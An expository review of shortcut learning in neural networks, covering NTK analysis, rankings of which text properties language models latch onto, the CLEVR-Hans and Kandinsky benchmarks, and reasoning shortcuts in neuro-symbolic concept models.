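Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that the penalty is not always enough. They analyse the neural tangent kernel, the fixed kernel of the lazy regime. Its eigenfunctions are a set of basic patterns, each with an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it. They study linear networks on data that fall into clusters, most of which follow a shortcut. The patterns that mark the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

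These patterns also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

p·m/(v + p·m²),

where p is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and compare a cluster with 47.5% of the data to one with 2.5%. If v = 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13 to one. If v = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71. Rare clusters thus lose most of their influence when the examples within each cluster vary a lot. Pictures of red circles vary in size, position and lighting, so a few of them may not be enough to give shape its proper weight, however long training continues.

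This calculation assumes a squared-error loss, which doesn't reward ever larger margins. Lim and colleagues prove that adding spectral decoupling to this loss leaves the boundary unchanged. With very strong spectral decoupling, the cross-entropy boundary approaches the squared-error one, which still favours the large clusters. Controlling margins can therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

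Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces. The labels the network followed matched its leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. They chose these labels after inspecting the network's predictions, so the test explains what the network learned but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

### One number for each property

To predict which condition a model will learn, one can measure how strongly it favours each one, as in the experiment on Spanish code and English prose. The experiment's 37 text properties also included formal style, first-person voice and whether the text contained lies.

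The researchers ran 1,326 contests, two for each pair of properties they tested. One training set might pair Spanish with code and English with prose, and the other Spanish with prose and English with code. In each contest, they measured the logarithm of the odds that the model gave one label over the other on the held-out cells. A value of 5 means odds of about 150 to one.

The strength scores work like chess ratings, in that the difference between two properties' scores should match the result when they compete. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model and, separately, trained probes on the activations of the unchanged model. The scores predicted the winner in 96.5% of pairs for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. If one property beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third.

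Properties that show in every word, such as the language or the replacement of letters by digits, were among the strongest, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. For example, when emotional tone competed with lying, the fine-tuned model labeled text by its tone. It gave an emotionally flat passage the label for flat text even though every sentence was false.

Fine-tuning and probing often favoured different properties. Which property a probe relied on depended mostly on how far each one shifted the model's average activations. For example, if one property shifts the activations by 3 and another shifts them by 1 in an unrelated direction, a probe that compares the averages of the two training classes weights the properties 9 to 1, the same ratio as for colour and shape in the additive model. Fine-tuning changes the activations, and the size of the initial shifts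 predicted less well which property it favoured. It gave much more weight to small inserted marks, such as a random string, than their effect on the average activations would suggest. Naming the intended property in the prompt also made the fine-tuned model rely more on it but barely affected the probe.

When the researchers exaggerated the losing property, the fine-tuned model's log-odds moved towards it by 3.7 on average. This reversed the outcome in 58% of near ties but not in decisive contests. Near ties were also unreliable because, in about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the model ended up giving one label to nearly every text and used neither property.

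A single number per property also can't explain every result. The model learned mood when trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when trained to distinguish confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones. Reversing the correlation also changed which property the model learned for sycophancy and hedging, and for a few other pairs. This happened almost only with fine-tuning, and usually when the model's activations already linked the two properties. But some linked pairs showed no reversal, and the researchers couldn't find the cause.

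In a further experiment, the researchers added a third cell to training, labelled by the weaker property, and held out only the fourth. The model labelled the fourth cell by the weaker property in 69% of cases. They counted these as successes because they wanted the model to use the weaker property, but for a conjunctive rule the same result would be a failure. Suppose colour is the stronger property and shape the weaker one, and the third cell is red circles, labelled negative. The three training cells fit both "square" and "red and square". A model that labels blue squares by shape alone has learned the harder condition but dropped the easier one. Adding one kind of near miss to training can thus reverse which condition the model drops. The reversal usually failed when the gap in strength was above about 12.7, and the failures mostly involved lying and similar properties.

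According to the project's write-up, an automated AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The writer thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and worries most about how the system generated the texts, which were only spot-checked. The broad ranking seems fairly reliable because similar rankings appeared in several other language models and with other training methods, but the details of particular contests are less reliable.

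### When a condition never varies

In the extreme case, a condition has the same value in every training example, so training never rewards the model for checking it. A model that could already check the condition before training often loses this ability, even though training doesn't penalise it either.

Another group of researchers tested this on large Qwen language models that already followed simple instructions about language and style. In one setting, each prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if a number was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise. They fine-tuned the model on another model's answers to prompts where the number was always below 0.9, then tested it with numbers above 0.9. In almost all settings of this kind, the model came to ignore the number and kept the style from training. Mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples didn't prevent this.

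Models ignored the language tag less often when it varied in training. When the tag always specified English in training, the model later answered in English even if the tag specified Spanish. When the tag varied among English, French and German, the model had to use it to choose the language, and it later followed the tag for Spanish too. The variation had to be substantial. When the tag varied only among English, British English and Scottish English, the model again learned to ignore a tag for Spanish.

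The researchers suggest that training may erode whatever the model doesn't need, or that always giving the same response saves work, but they consider neither explanation complete. Small changes could also reverse the outcome. A model trained with the tag always set to Spanish still switched to English on request.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) found a related failure when sentence structure never varied within a subject area. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models to complete facts, such as the country that goes with a city, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, was right on 93% of prompts with the training wording. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, it still gave the original answer 90% of the time. When they put the same facts into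 a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell to 42%. A correct response should have depended on the prompt's meaning, but in training the sentence pattern alone had always been enough to identify the type of fact.

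## Image classifiers trained on scenes defined by several objects and attributes

The language models above dropped a condition that never varied in training. Image classifiers can make the opposite mistake, adding an irrelevant property to the rule if it never varies among the positive examples. The best-known test of this is CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes from *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021). It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

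### Rules and confounders in CLEVR-Hans

The scenes come from the generator used for CLEVR, an older dataset for testing visual reasoning. Most contain three to ten objects. Each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of rubber or metal, in one of eight colours. Each class rule requires certain objects to be present, and other objects fill the rest of the scene. In the smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, two of the three classes have a confounder, a property that accompanies the class in training but is not part of its rule.

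| Class | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube and large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has any colour |
| 2 | small metal cube and small sphere | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | no confounder | no confounder |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The validation set has the same confounders as the training set, so it is an in-distribution test. The test set is out-of-distribution.

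No image satisfies two of these rules, but an object from one rule can appear in images of another class. For example, a class 3 image may contain a large grey cube without a large cylinder, which makes it a near miss for class 1. Every image belongs to one of the three classes, so the network does not need a "none of these" output. It will label a scene with a large red cube and a large cylinder as class 1 if the scene looks more like class 1 than like the other two.

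CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these classes and adds four with more complicated rules:

- a small cyan object in front of two red ones (in training, the cyan object is always a small cube)
- at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one
- three spheres in the left half of the picture, sometimes with three metal cylinders in the right half
- three metal cylinders in the right half

Stammer and colleagues count four of the seven classes as confounded, but by their description only three differ between training and test.

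### Added conditions, dropped conditions and undecided cases

Stammer and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network, a shortened ResNet, and a neuro-symbolic model, which separates perception from reasoning. Its perception network turns the picture into a table with a row for each object and columns for shape, size, material, colour and position. This network had already learned to do so from ordinary CLEVR scenes with attribute labels. A Transformer for unordered sets then predicts the class from the table. The researchers also trained a version of each model with corrective feedback.

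| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| The same, with feedback on heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, with feedback on objects | 100% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

These figures are averages over the classes. On CLEVR-Hans3, most of the convolutional network's errors were in class 1. If it made no errors on the other two classes, its 70.3% average implies 11% accuracy on class 1, and any errors on those classes would raise that figure. With eight colours, about one large cube in eight is still grey in the test set, so a network that classified only scenes with a grey large cube as class 1 would score around 12.5%. The convolutional network evidently relied heavily on grey. The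 neuro-symbolic model was right on 53.0% of class 1, which means it averaged 96% on the other two.

The drop in class 1 therefore shows that the network added a condition to the rule, because the test images satisfy the rule and the planted difference is the cube's colour. It doesn't show whether the network also left out one of the rule's own conditions, such as the cylinder. By a rough estimate, one in 20 images from the other classes contains a large grey cube by chance. A network that put all of them in class 1 would lose about three points on the validation set. The convolutional network lost less than half a point, so it wasn't relying on the grey cube alone. But it could have ruled out the other classes by their own objects without ever checking for the cylinder.

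In class 2, the convolutional network had no difficulty when the sphere was rubber, so it had not added the condition "the sphere is metal". It may have learned the rule, or it may have ignored material altogether, including the rule's requirement that the cube be metal. The test can't separate these explanations well, since the cube is metal in every class 2 image. Stammer and colleagues suggest that material was harder for the convolutional network to pick up than for the neuro-symbolic model, which makes it plausible that the network ignored material.

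The class 3 score can't show whether a classifier learned each condition or a shortcut, because the rule's objects have the same properties in training and test. The same is true of the CLEVR-Hans7 classes that don't change between training and test. The score for the class with the cyan object could show whether a classifier added a shape or size condition, but the overall average hides that score.

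Some direct evidence of dropped conditions comes from a different classifier. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a system that groups object properties into concepts without labels and trains a classifier on those concepts. The researchers listed the concepts that the classifier relied on for one object in each rule, and a person interpreted the list. The readings were "a large gray object" for class 1, which omits cube; "a small cube" for class 2, which omits metal; and "a blue sphere" for class 3, which omits large. One of the concepts covered both red and grey, so the interpretation was not always clear-cut and the evidence is suggestive at best. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar problem in a system of cooperating agents, whose accuracy was 78.5% with the confounders and 52.6% without them. It attributes the low score partly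 to confusion between objects of the same shape, whatever their other properties.

The convolutional network lost 29 points on CLEVR-Hans3 but only 12 on CLEVR-Hans7. Much of the difference comes from averaging over seven classes instead of three, which would reduce the same loss in class 1 to 12.5 points overall. However, the models also did better on the three shared classes when they trained on all seven. Stammer and colleagues suggest that with more classes, more images contain a large grey cube but belong to other classes, so the models rely less on grey. Such images still don't show that the cube may have another colour. Only a positive example could do that, for the reasons given earlier about positives that all share a property.

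### Why a heat map cannot separate "large cube" from "grey cube"

The researchers used Grad-CAM to see what the convolutional network relied on. Grad-CAM produces a heat map, with one number for each location, of the regions that most affect the output. The cube's size, shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so a network that requires a large cube and one that requires a grey cube would highlight the same patch. The map can expose a shortcut elsewhere in the picture, such as a white border, but not one on the relevant object.

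Stammer and colleagues give a simpler example with handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training set, but the colours no longer matched the digits in the test set. A small network scored 100% on the training set and 23% on the test set. When it misclassified a zero in the nines' colour as a nine, the heat map covered the zero, as it would have if the network had relied on shape.

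Feedback on heat maps has the same limitation. The researchers gave the convolutional network masks of the relevant objects and penalised it when its heat maps differed from them. The maps improved visibly, but accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose by less than half a point. The feedback helped more on CLEVR-Hans7, where accuracy rose by almost five points.

The neuro-symbolic model allows a finer explanation because its table has separate entries for "large", "cube" and "grey". A method called integrated gradients scores each entry by adding up its effect on the output as the table changes gradually from all zeros to its actual values. A high score for "grey" in the cube's row shows that the model has added this colour as a condition. The researchers could therefore add a second term to the loss that penalised the difference between these scores and the true rule.

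This feedback raised test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 from 81.7% to 91.3%. The corrected model was almost perfect when given error-free tables instead of the perception network's output, so most of the remaining errors came from perception. The feedback worked less well for rules that involve counting. On CLEVR-Hans7, the error in the explanations fell by 54% overall, but by only 29% for the cyan-object class and the three-sphere class.

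The main limitation is that the feedback was simulated and contained the complete rule for every class. Someone who can give such feedback already knows which conditions matter and could write the rule down.

Stammer and colleagues also tried a much smaller correction, a single instruction never to use grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to 83%, although neither of their rules mentions grey. Results varied a lot between runs. The cause is unclear, but the extra loss term may have interfered with learning the rest of the task. *Neural Concept Binder* reports that setting the "grey" concept to zero worked better than a loss term, which would fit this explanation.

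### Systems that are given the rule and systems that learn it

In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (Shindo, Dhami and Kersting, 2021), the researchers write the rules as a logic program, so the system doesn't have to learn them. A perception network trained on CLEVR estimates the probability of each property for each object. For class 1, the system multiplies four probabilities for every pair of objects: that the first is large, that it is a cube, that the second is large, and that it is a cylinder. The class score is roughly the highest product among the pairs. If all four probabilities are 0.98, the product is 0.92. The calculation doesn't use the cube's colour, so the confounder can't affect the score.

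The system scored 98.2% on the CLEVR-Hans3 validation set and 98.4% on the test set. On CLEVR-Hans7, it scored 93.6% in validation and 92.2% on the test set. These results measure how well the perception network recognises objects. They show that the task can be solved from the images, but they don't show that any network learned the conditions from class labels.

Systems that must find the rule themselves vary much more. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) retrained the 2021 neuro-symbolic model and found nearly the same drop in accuracy from validation to test as before. Their own system, which classifies a scene by using stored cases as arguments for and against each class, had almost no drop but was right only about three quarters of the time on both sets. A system can therefore show a small drop even when it has learned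 the rule poorly.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, gave the task to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that accepts pictures and text. On its own, the model classified about half of the test pictures correctly. They then had the model describe the pictures as logical facts and propose the general form of a rule, and a separate logic program searched for a rule of that form that fitted the facts. This raised test accuracy by 30 points. The model is very small by the standards of late 2026, so its score without the logic program is a poor guide to what leading models can do.

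The best results come from programs that search for logical rules over a table of objects. Producing the table usually takes many attribute labels, but *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) reached 97% test accuracy with labels for only 5% of the training images, or 450 pictures. Its perception network builds on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and also learns by reconstructing unlabelled pictures. With only 90 labelled pictures, accuracy averaged 71% and varied widely between runs. Without DINOv2, the system needed labels for 75% of the images to reach 97%.

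| System | What it receives besides pictures and classes | With confounders | Without confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reasoning (Shindo and colleagues) | attribute labels and the rules | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| 2021 neuro-symbolic model, retrained (de Olim Gaul and colleagues) | attribute labels | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| Arguing cases (de Olim Gaul and colleagues) | attribute labels | 75.6% | 75.1% |
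| Qwen alone (Peng and colleagues) | general pretraining | 54.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen with a logic program (Peng and colleagues) | general pretraining | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| Logical rule learner with 5% labels (Tiwari and colleagues) | 450 pictures with attribute labels, DINOv2 | 98.2% | 97.0% |

The rule "large grey cube and large cylinder" also fits every training label, so the rule learner's success here must depend partly on how it chooses among rules that fit. Good perception can't fully explain it. When Tiwari and colleagues gave their rule learner perfect tables, it scored 100% both with and without the confounders, whereas the 2021 model lost 17 points on tables that were already good. A learner that starts from general rules and adds conditions only when necessary, like Haussler's greedy method, would never add grey. But it would also leave out a real condition if the training data had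 no near misses for it. CLEVR-Hans does not deliberately remove near misses, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a learner avoids this error.

Classifiers without explicit logic can also reduce the drop. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary neural classifiers on concepts that another network had discovered without labels. With confounders in all the training images, a non-linear classifier scored 98.7% on confounded images and 95.0% on clean ones. Their own method adds one network that selects a few concepts supporting the right answer and another that selects concepts meant to mislead, and the classifier sees only the selected concepts. With no clean training images, this method scored slightly lower on clean images, at 94.2%. Its score rose to 97.1% with 105 clean training images and to 98.9% with 525. The large cube comes in various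 colours in the clean images, so some of these images directly contradict the added condition.

The plain network also has the capacity for these rules. Turan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 directly on pixels, using a version of CLEVR-Hans3 without confounders, and it scored 97.9%. So the 70% in the original experiment is due much more to the training data than to the limits of the architecture. Training details also matter. The ResNet-18 of de Olim Gaul and colleagues reached only 59% even with the confounders present, so its 49% on the clean test provides little evidence about shortcuts.

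### Kandinsky patterns

Kandinsky patterns are a second family of pictures with rule-based labels. Each picture is a flat arrangement of red, blue or yellow circles, squares and triangles, labeled by whether it follows a given pattern. Shindo and colleagues tested six patterns. They used 5,000 training and 2,000 test pictures for five of them, and 1,000 and 500 for the other. Half the pictures followed the pattern, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

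They compared three systems. A ResNet-50 learned from the pictures and labels alone. The second system combined an object detector, trained beforehand on 15,000 labelled pictures, with a small network that had to learn the pattern. The third, their forward reasoner, used the same kind of detector but was given the rules.

| Pattern | ResNet-50 | Detector and small network | Forward reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
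| Two pairs of equal shapes, one pair matching in colour and one not | 50.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Three such pairs, one matching in colour | 51.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Two objects close together | 54.5% | 91.4% | 100% |
| A red triangle close to an object of another shape and colour | 57.2% | 78.4% | 95.6% |
| Five objects in a line, two of them identical in shape and colour | 51.9% | 66.2% | 100% |
| Three red, three blue and three yellow objects | 50.8% | 50.8% | 95.2% |

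The ResNet-50 and the small network classified all their training pictures correctly. The test pictures follow the same patterns, and nobody planted a confounder. The ResNet-50 therefore seems to have failed because it memorised whole pictures, so its failure can't show which conditions it would add or drop. Object information helped the small network a great deal on some patterns and not at all on the last.

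Most of these rules depend on comparisons between objects, such as whether two have the same shape, so no single property of one object predicts the label, as with XOR. In CLEVR-Hans3, each rule specifies fixed properties, which may be why a similar network could learn those rules from clean images. The red triangle rule is a partial exception to the reliance on comparisons, since the triangle's colour and shape are fixed, and the ResNet-50 did least badly on it.

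The original version of the last pattern also includes counterfactual pictures, which, like near misses, exclude simple rules that would otherwise fit. Shindo and colleagues left these pictures out to make the problem easier, so even the forward reasoner's 95.2% doesn't show how it would do on the hardest negatives.

### Do synthetic scenes exaggerate the problem?

These training scenes probably make a shortcut easier to learn than ordinary photographs would. Every large cube in class 1 is grey in training, and colour is one of the easiest properties for a network to learn. Collections of ordinary photographs usually contain some exceptions to such a pattern, and about a hundred exceptions made a visible difference in the experiments of Turan and colleagues. Their classifiers started from ready-made concepts, though, and a network that starts from pixels may need more exceptions.

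Real data can still contain correlations about as strong as the planted ones. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of shortcuts in clinical speech recordings, describes two cases from earlier research. Some models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays did just as well when the researchers covered the lungs. In a collection of speech recordings, a classifier identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. In both cases, spurious features replaced the intended evidence entirely. Neither case shows how often networks add or drop one condition of a conjunction.

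Synthetic scenes also make part of the task easier. Every CLEVR object belongs to one of 96 kinds, and the perception networks in the systems above could be trained on scenes of the same type. Photographs have no such complete list of properties. COCOLogic, a benchmark that Turan and colleagues also used, applies compositional rules to real photographs. A ResNet-50 scored 65.8% on COCOLogic, and their own method scored 75.4%. On clean CLEVR-Hans3, the ResNet-18 scored 97.9% and their method 98.9%. The two benchmarks have different rules and numbers of classes, so the comparison is rough, and some of the gap must come from objects that are hard to recognise. An overall score on photographs can't separate those recognition errors from failures to learn conditions of the rule, whereas in a generated scene a researcher can test a single condition by changing the colour of one cube and nothing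 else.

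## Networks with a built-in concept layer

Some networks have a layer with one unit for each condition. The first part, the concept extractor, turns a picture into a value for each condition, and the second part computes the label from those values alone. If the designer fixes the second part to "A and B", the network can't leave a condition out of the rule. But a unit named "red" may still respond to something other than redness, because the combined label provides no separate check on each unit.

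A network can fit the training labels as well as possible while its concepts differ from the true ones. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The neuro-symbolic model in the CLEVR-Hans experiments largely avoided the problem because its perception network had already learned from attribute labels. Without such labels, only the combined label and the rule determine what the concept units learn to represent.

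### How the label reaches the concept units

Suppose unit A outputs a probability a that the shape is red, and unit B a probability b that it is a square. DeepProbLog, a system that builds logical rules into neural networks, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of every combination of concept values that would produce it. If the rule is "red and square", only one combination gives a positive label, so the probability of a positive is ab. The loss is −log(ab) on a positive example and −log(1 − ab) on a negative one.

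A red square therefore pushes the outputs of both units, a and b, towards "true". A red circle pushes b down if a is already high. On a blue circle, the gradient for b contains the factor a, so if unit A outputs 0.01, unit B learns almost nothing. The loss on a negative example is zero as soon as either unit outputs 0, even if the example meets that unit's condition.

Two other common designs use the rule differently. The semantic loss penalises a network for concept values that contradict the label, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Marconato and colleagues prove that all three designs have the same solutions when each picture gets definite concept values, so switching between them doesn't remove reasoning shortcuts.

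### Twenty-seven mappings, one of them intended

Assume that both units receive the whole picture and that the extractor treats all pictures from the same cell alike. Its behaviour is then a mapping from the four true cells to four possible pairs of concept values. A red square has to map to "true, true", the only pair with a positive label. Each of the other three cells can map to any of the three remaining pairs. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that reproduce every label, even though the training set contains all four cells. Four of them look like this, with unit A's output first:

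| True cell | Intended | Units swapped | A computes the label, B is constant | Both compute the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | true, true | true, true | true, true | true, true |
| Red circle | true, false | false, true | false, true | false, false |
| Blue square | false, true | true, false | false, true | false, false |
| Blue circle | false, false | false, false | false, true | false, false |

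In the fourth column, the extractor has learned the whole rule by itself and passes the answer through unit A, so the "and" that follows doesn't change it. Unit A represents colour correctly in only four of the 27 mappings, and unit B represents shape correctly in four. Both are correct in one mapping, and neither is correct in 20.

A test of labels alone can't distinguish these mappings, however carefully the tester picks near misses. All 27 networks pass the recolouring test, so in the behavioural sense they have learned both conditions. The mappings differ when someone uses a unit by itself. If an engineer reuses the units from the fourth column for the rule "red and not square", the new classifier will never give a positive label, because unit B always outputs "true".

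The count changes if each unit receives only its own part of the input, for example if A and B concern two separate objects and each unit receives a picture of one of them. Each unit then has only two outputs to learn, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false, so there are 16 candidate mappings for the pair. Examples with both conditions true force both units to output "true" when their own condition holds. A-only examples then force unit B to output "false" when B is false, and B-only examples do the same for unit A. This leaves only the intended mapping, even without examples where both conditions are false.

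If the training data has no A-only examples, the labels don't determine unit B's output when B is false. Both-false examples don't help, because unit A already outputs "false" on them. Unit B can therefore output "true" for every input and still fit all the labels. In that case the network drops condition B, as an ordinary network can without A-only examples, although the rule at the top is still "A and B". If the B-only examples are missing too, three mappings fit the labels.

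For the rule "red and square", it is hard to give the colour and shape units separate inputs, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A designer could give the shape unit only an outline, but would have to know in advance which part of the input carries which condition.

### The general count and its four causes

Marconato and colleagues give a formula, for any fixed rule, that counts the ways an extractor can map true concept values to predicted ones and still get every label right. They assume that a picture determines its true concept values and that those values determine the label. If the extractor is unrestricted and every combination of values occurs in training, the count is the product of nⁿ over all labels, where n is the number of combinations that share a label. A two-condition conjunction gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27, and a three-condition conjunction gives 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543.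 The parity of three bits (whether an odd number of them are true) gives fewer, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

However, a conjunction is less ambiguous than parity when each unit may depend on only one condition and no two units share a condition. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts these restricted mappings without training a network. For three conditions, it finds six mappings for a conjunction and 24 for parity, including the intended one in each case. The six are the ways to assign three conditions to three units. Parity allows more because flipping two units at once leaves it unchanged. With a single training example, the count for the conjunction is 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative, so a positive example is again much more informative.

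The formula shows four causes: the rule, the combinations in the training set, the training objective, and the architecture of the extractor. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the effect of the rule with a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The car may therefore go only if there is no pedestrian and no red light, which is a conjunction. An extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights gets every label right, even on a complete training set. If engineers reused this extractor in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then ignore pedestrians too.

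Their digit examples show how missing combinations can allow a shortcut. A network receives two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If it applies the same extractor to each digit separately and training includes all pairs, no shortcut is possible, because the extractor must read each digit c correctly for two copies of it to add up to 2c. In a harder version, training includes only a few pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. The even pairs are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. An extractor that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 both as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all four sums right, although it misreads every even digit.

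### Accurate labels from inaccurate concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues built their benchmark suite, rsbench, to measure how much label accuracy and concept accuracy differ in trained networks. They compared five kinds of model on three tasks. The first is the digit task with missing pairs. In the second, Kand-Logic, the model must decide whether several pictures of coloured shapes follow a common pattern. In the third, SDD-OIA, it must decide which driving actions are allowed in computer-generated traffic scenes.

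The table gives F1 scores for labels, followed by F1 scores for concepts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. The last column gives the label score on traffic scenes under a changed rule that lets an emergency vehicle pass red lights.

| Model | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Traffic scenes | Traffic, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
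| Logic Tensor Network | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Classifier on CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog shows the clearest reasoning shortcut on the digit sums, where it predicts nearly all the labels correctly but almost none of the digits. The concept bottleneck model learns its final layer, a weighted sum, instead of receiving the rule. It also received condition labels for some concepts, on 20 to about 700 examples depending on the task, which probably explains its better concept scores. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, its label scores on the last two tasks are low because a weighted sum can't express those rules well.

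The concept scores in the last two rows are less reliable. Neither model has a concept layer, so the researchers estimated its concepts with a probe-based method, which they warn can underestimate what a network has learned. A plain network also has no separate rule for an engineer to replace, so its drop under the changed rule is hard to compare with DeepProbLog's.

DeepProbLog's accuracy was also measured on two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether two equations between handwritten digits were true. It got 80% of the labels right but only 11% of the digits, about what guessing would give. In the other, the label was the parity of four bits, with a separate extractor for each bit. DeepProbLog reached 99% on labels and 51% on the bits. Parity stays the same when an even number of extractors flip their bits. There are eight ways for this to happen, including no flips, and six of them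 flip exactly two bits. A typical run should therefore get half the bits right, which is close to the measured 51%.

None of these tasks is a plain conjunction, so the scores can't show how often a trained network would learn one of the 26 wrong mappings for "red and square". Training might well favour some of these mappings over others, for instance because "red" is easier to compute than the whole label.

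### Which remedies work

Marconato and colleagues analyse several remedies, each of which rules out some of the mappings. Applied to "red and square", their formulas give these counts:

| Training setup | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Combined label, all four cells | 27 |
| Plus both condition labels on red circles | 9 |
| Plus reconstruction of the picture | 6 |
| Plus a second label, for "red or square" | 4 |
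| Plus the second label and reconstruction | 2 |
| Plus both condition labels in every cell | 1 |
| Combined label, each unit receives only its own part | 1 |
| The same, but without A-only examples | 2 |

In reconstruction, a second network has to rebuild the picture from the concept values and some extra variables for style. It could not tell apart two cells with the same concept values, so all four cells need different values. This rules out the constant unit but not the swapped units, which remain possible even when the network also learns "red or square". The count assumes that the style variables carry no information about colour or shape, but a real network could easily encode the colour in them.

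Separate processing worked best in the experiments with complete data. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the parity of three bits and on digit sums, with all combinations present, and kept 30 runs per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Every parity run and 83% to 100% of the digit-sum runs ended in a shortcut when the extractor processed the whole input at once, but no run did with separate processing.

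Separate processing was not enough on the digit task with missing pairs, where the researchers also tried condition labels for the digits 4 and 9. With these labels, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1%, even though the two labels should in theory determine all ten digits, because the sums link the even digits to 4 and the odd ones to 9. The score rose to 88% only after the researchers added a term that rewards the network for using all ten digit values equally often, and to 96% after they added reconstruction as well. Logic Tensor Networks reached 99% with the labels and the extra term, while the semantic loss never got above 62%. So training may not find the perfect solution even when a remedy leaves only one. The researchers also chose training settings by label performance, which gave them no reason to prefer settings that produced good concepts.

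Adding a second task worked better. Networks trained only on the sums of a few digit pairs had concept scores of about zero, and those trained only on the products scored between 38% and 78%. Training on both raised the scores to at least 98% for all three methods. Only the intended reading of the digits fits both the sums and the products. But a builder has to find a second task that uses the same conditions and rules out the remaining unintended mappings. The "red or square" example shows that not every task does this.

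Results on real driving images were less encouraging. On BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam frames with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71% on actions and 39% on concepts. Training with labels for all the concepts raised the concept score to about 61% but lowered the action score to 68%. Some of the annotations were poor, especially for left turns, so concept labels help only as far as they are accurate.

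### When the network also learns the rule

If the builder doesn't know the rule, the network can learn that too. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The units then have no preassigned meanings, so they can swap places, or one can output "true" for blue instead of red, without harm as long as the learned rule compensates. Bortolotti and colleagues call any other perfect fit a joint reasoning shortcut.

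When the data for "red and square" include all four cells and both units receive the whole picture, 216 combinations of extractor and rule fit the labels. Eight of these are the intended solution under different names. The gap grows quickly with the number of concept values. For deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned.

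Separate inputs again solve the problem for a conjunction if no cell is missing, since only four combinations of concept units and rule then fit the data, and all four are harmless renamings. Without A-only examples, 24 combinations fit, and 20 of them are bad. In 16 of those 20, unit B is constant. In the other four, both units track their conditions perfectly, but the learned rule ignores unit B. A network that learns its own rule can drop a condition in its concept units or in the rule, so accurate concept units don't prove that the output uses them.

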